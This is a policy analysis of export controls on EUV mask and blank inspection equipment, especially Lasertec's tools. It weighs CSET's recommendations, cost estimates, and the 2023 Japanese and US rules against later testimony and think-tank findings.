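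Even so, chipmakers managed up to 2024 without relying mainly on ACTIS, partly because blank makers had already screened the plates with EUV light. Blank inspection has no comparable fallback, because longer wavelengths miss many of the buried defects and a print check can find them only after the mask shop has paid to write the pattern. Lasertec's blank inspection machine, ABICS, is therefore more likely to be indispensable than the better-known ACTIS, although the evidence that Lasertec is the only seller is weaker for ABICS.

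## What export controls did CSET recommend, and would they work on mask inspection?

Khan recommended that the United States and its allies stop selling China the equipment for making advanced chips but keep selling it most chips. Mask inspection was a minor part of that plan. Japan and the United States have since restricted exports of machines that inspect EUV masks. These restrictions add little to the existing ban on EUV scanners unless China builds its own.

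### Block the machines, sell the chips

Khan sets out the argument in CSET's companion paper, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. China imports most of the chips it uses. Its subsidies are meant to change that, but its chip factories still have to buy their most advanced machines and materials abroad. If the exporting countries refuse to supply these, the factories can't move to more advanced nodes, and China has to keep importing advanced chips. The exporters can then deny chips to particular buyers or for particular uses, such as military AI, AI-enabled surveillance and the design of nuclear weapons.

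He would let ordinary commercial customers in China keep buying American and allied chips. This private spending runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, far more than China's chip subsidies, and he wants it to keep supporting the exporters' industries. If equipment controls failed or proved politically impossible, he would restrict chip-design software and intellectual property instead.

### Three versions of an equipment control

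Khan's option 1A covers only lithography. The Netherlands and Japan would withhold EUV and ArF immersion scanners, and the United States and Germany would control scanner parts such as light sources and mirrors. The option is attractive because it is simple. Governments can choose a cut-off because each type of scanner suits particular nodes, and a factory that can't get the scanner has no reason to buy the other machines for the same production line. But the Netherlands might refuse to take part.

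In that case, Option 1B would have the United States and Japan lead controls on other equipment, such as advanced etching tools, ion implanters, and metrology and inspection tools. Khan expected these controls to work for a shorter time, because China was more likely to succeed in making such equipment itself. They would also be harder to administer. Many of these machines can be used at several nodes, so licensing officers would have to consider which factory was buying them.

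Option 1C combines the two. The United States makes no EUV or ArF immersion scanners, so under option 1A it would mostly be asking other countries to give up sales. Khan thought the Dutch and Japanese would be more willing to do so if American firms gave up sales too. He concedes in an endnote that American firms would give up less than it appears, since a Chinese factory without scanners would buy less American equipment anyway.

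Whichever option governments chose, Khan wanted a presumption of denial. Officials would refuse a licence to export to a Chinese chip factory unless there was a good reason to grant it. Case-by-case review had blocked very few exports. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* reports that American exporters filed seven licence applications for chipmaking equipment in 2018, and the government approved them all.

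Khan also wanted plurilateral controls, meaning that every country that makes an item should restrict it, or none should. After the United States restricted satellite exports on its own, foreign firms began building satellites for the customers that American firms could no longer serve. The main international body for such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, so he proposed a smaller forum of chip-producing countries.

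### Where mask inspection fits

Khan's appendix lists mask inspection and repair tools under lithography, and identifies the United States, Japan and Germany as the smallest group of countries that could control them. It shows no control on China's access to these tools as of January 2021, although it lists EUV scanners and EUV masks as already controlled.

Despite that placement, the text of option 1A does not mention mask inspection. Option 1B includes "various types of metrology and inspection tools". But the extra partners Khan suggests for those tools are the Netherlands, Germany, Israel, South Korea and France, the same five that his appendix lists for wafer inspection, so he probably meant wafer inspection. Mask inspection would be covered only if governments extended their controls to the lesser chokepoints in the appendix.

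A control limited to EUV mask inspection might not need all three countries. Germany is probably on Khan's list because of Zeiss's review and repair tools. Japan alone could cut off the supply of actinic inspection tools as long as Lasertec has no competitor, and Japan and the United States together could cut off the other known EUV mask inspection tools. Khan's requirement that all producers take part, usually the hardest to meet, is therefore fairly easy to meet for these tools.

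### What would exporters lose?

Khan measures the cost to equipment makers in gross margin, which is revenue minus the cost of making the goods, because a firm that loses a sale also saves the expense of building the machine. He starts from projected spending of $13.2 billion on equipment for chip factories in China in 2021. American, Japanese and Dutch firms would receive about $12.5 billion of it, with a gross margin of 45 percent. He assumes that their sales would stay depressed for two years:

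$12.5 billion × 0.45 × 2 ≈ $11.2 billion.

Building a replacement factory elsewhere takes about three years. Khan subtracts one year for order backlogs, advance notice of the controls and equipment deliveries before the building is finished, which gives the two years. He suggests that governments cover the loss by paying for an equal amount of research and development.

The $11.2 billion loss applies if the controls cover every chip factory in China. It falls to $920 million if they cover only factories at 16 nanometres and below, which account for 8.2 percent of the projected spending. It is minimal if they cover only factories at 5 nanometres and below, because Khan's figures show no Chinese spending there. EUV mask inspection belongs in this group because Khan treats EUV as necessary starting at 5 nanometres, so a control on it would have cost exporters almost nothing in 2021.

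Much more money is now at stake in broader controls. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) reports that in 2024 the three leading American toolmakers sold China over $20 billion of equipment, ASML over $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron over $5.5 billion. With that total of $37 billion in place of Khan's $12.5 billion, the same formula gives a loss of about $33 billion.

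Critics argue that companies would have spent some of the lost revenue on research, so the controls weaken the exporters' technological lead. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that most of the demand moves elsewhere. If China can't make an advanced chip, a factory in another country will buy the equipment and make it. ASML's finance chief told analysts in July 2024 that the company forecasts sales from global demand for wafers, wherever they are made.

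Lasertec has less to lose from export controls on China than the big toolmakers. Its three main customers, none of them Chinese, accounted for about four-fifths of its sales in the year to June 2025. Chinese companies accounted for at most the remaining fifth, including any purchases of machines for older masks.

### Does the control add anything to the scanner ban?

Khan's argument for option 1A is also an argument against a separate control on mask inspection machines. An EUV mask is useful for production only in an EUV scanner, so a country without scanners has no production masks to inspect. A separate control would still have some value, though far less than the scanner ban, because it would stop Chinese engineers from taking an inspection machine apart to copy it, or from using one to improve their masks and blanks before a scanner was ready.

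The best reply is Khan's argument for option 1C, which he describes as insurance. If exporters restrict only lithography, China can concentrate its subsidies there and import everything else once it has a scanner. If they restrict the other equipment too, China has to develop all of the equipment in parallel.

How much that insurance is worth depends on which machine takes longer to develop. Suppose China needs *S* years to build a usable scanner and *M* years to develop adequate mask inspection, and works on both at once. The inspection control then delays EUV chipmaking by

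max(0, *M* − *S*) years.

The control causes a delay only if inspection takes longer than the scanner. If inspection takes twelve years and the scanner takes eight, for example, the delay is four years.

There are reasons to expect *M* to be the smaller number. By the time China has a working scanner, it will have made an EUV light source and precise mirrors, and some of that knowledge should help with inspection. China's first EUV factories could also do without a copy of ACTIS, as most of the industry did up to 2024, if they accepted more defects. But Lasertec needed 18 years, and the scanner is likely to get more of China's money and talent. The control is most likely to cause a delay in blank inspection, where the substitutes are worst.

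The insurance also matters more if China is likely to build its own scanner. In 2021 Khan thought China would need at least a decade to develop a commercial one and might never succeed. McGuire cites ASML's chief executive, who estimated in December 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years from matching the company's most advanced machines. A year later, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. ASML first sold an EUV machine in 2010 and took about ten more years to produce one that Khan considers viable for mass production. At that pace, the Shenzhen prototype would lead to volume production in the mid-2030s at the earliest. This is still slow, but it makes the insurance look more useful than it did in 2021.

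If governments waited to restrict inspection machines until a Chinese scanner was nearly ready, Chinese companies could stockpile the machines first. CSIS found that Chinese companies bought foreign equipment early because they expected tighter controls, and that many of the machines were probably still uninstalled in 2024. An early control prevents this, and for EUV mask inspection it has little downside.

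Another common objection is that controls push China to develop replacements. CSIS points out that in 2015, years before the modern controls began, China set a target of producing EUV lithography equipment by 2030. But it accepts that the controls strengthened China's motivation. For example, the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from YMTC's supply chain, starting in 2019, when no significant American control applied to the company. The effect is probably weaker in EUV mask inspection. A ban protects Chinese start-ups from competition with Lasertec, but they won't have many customers until China has EUV scanners to make masks for.

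### What Japan and the United States did

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It then asked Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar rules, according to a law firm's briefing, *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023). Japan's trade ministry published its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect two months later, adding 23 items to the export control list. Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Government Imposes Additional Controls on Semiconductor Related Items* (2023) classes only one of the 23 as inspection equipment, and that item covers equipment for inspecting EUV masks.

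The Japanese item covers equipment designed to inspect either mask blanks or patterned masks for EUV chipmaking. (A translation slip makes the English list by Nakagawa and colleagues read as if the item covered the blanks themselves.) The item does not specify an inspection wavelength, so it applies to ABICS and ACTIS and also to longer-wavelength machines designed for EUV masks. It is narrower than Khan's category because it leaves out inspection of older masks and does not mention repair. But the same ordinance also restricts EUV pellicles, the equipment for making them, and machines that deposit the mask's mirror layers, so a Chinese EUV mask shop would struggle to equip itself from Japan.

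The Japanese rules apply to every destination, but the type of licence varies by country. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that exporters can use general bulk licences for friendly countries, but for China they need either an individual licence or a special bulk licence for an established customer. The ordinance only defines the items and contains no presumption of denial like the one Khan wanted, so the strictness of the control depends on how the ministry handles applications.

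The American item is almost identical. Base's *ECCN 3B002*, an online copy of the control list, gives it as "Inspection equipment designed for 'EUV' mask blanks or 'EUV' patterned masks." The item probably dates from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added equipment to that heading. Both countries with known sellers of this kind of machine have therefore done roughly what Khan's appendix implied, though this isn't evidence that either government was following CSET.

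An American control alone would have been easier to avoid. *Preserving the Chokepoints* found that the share of KLA's manufacturing property located abroad rose from zero in 2005 to 67 percent in 2020. KLA had other reasons to expand abroad, including access to engineers and customers, but controls that apply only to exports from American soil give firms another reason to do so. CSIS calculates that the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.6 times American exports of such equipment to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024.

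The United States responded in December 2024 by extending its rules to more equipment made abroad with American technology. McGuire says the extended rules are almost impossible to design around, because every such machine contains chips made with American tools. But they exempt 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, so the Japanese government still decides whether Lasertec can ship an EUV inspection machine from Japan to China.

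### Gaps that remain

The worst gaps between allied rules are outside EUV mask inspection. McGuire says that Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell some ArF immersion scanners to China, service machines at its advanced factories, and supply those factories with less advanced equipment. He cites a congressional investigation which found that ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue between 2022 and 2024 from Chinese customers that American firms could not supply.

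A gap in the rules on components matters more for masks. According to McGuire, allied firms may still sell parts to Chinese toolmakers unless the parts are specially designed for an export-controlled machine. A Chinese start-up that can't buy a Lasertec machine may therefore be able to buy general-purpose lasers, stages or detectors in Japan and build its own.

Governments have also begun to restrict one of the substitutes, the print check, which needs a wafer inspection machine that can find very small defects. An American export control covers machines that detect defects of 21 nanometres or less on 300-millimetre wafers. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese guide to the export rules, lists this control alongside a newer item on Japan's own list but cautions that the two may not match exactly. The American control applies only to sales to certain Chinese factories. McGuire wants to extend it to all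 of China, along with controls on all equipment that can process 300-millimetre wafers.

His testimony attributes the entire market for metrology and inspection tools to five companies and leaves out Lasertec. But one of his proposals could affect Lasertec directly. He proposes that the United States suspend its exemptions for allies until their controls fully match its own. If the government adopted this, Japan would have to match the American rules, or Washington would apply them to Lasertec's exports.
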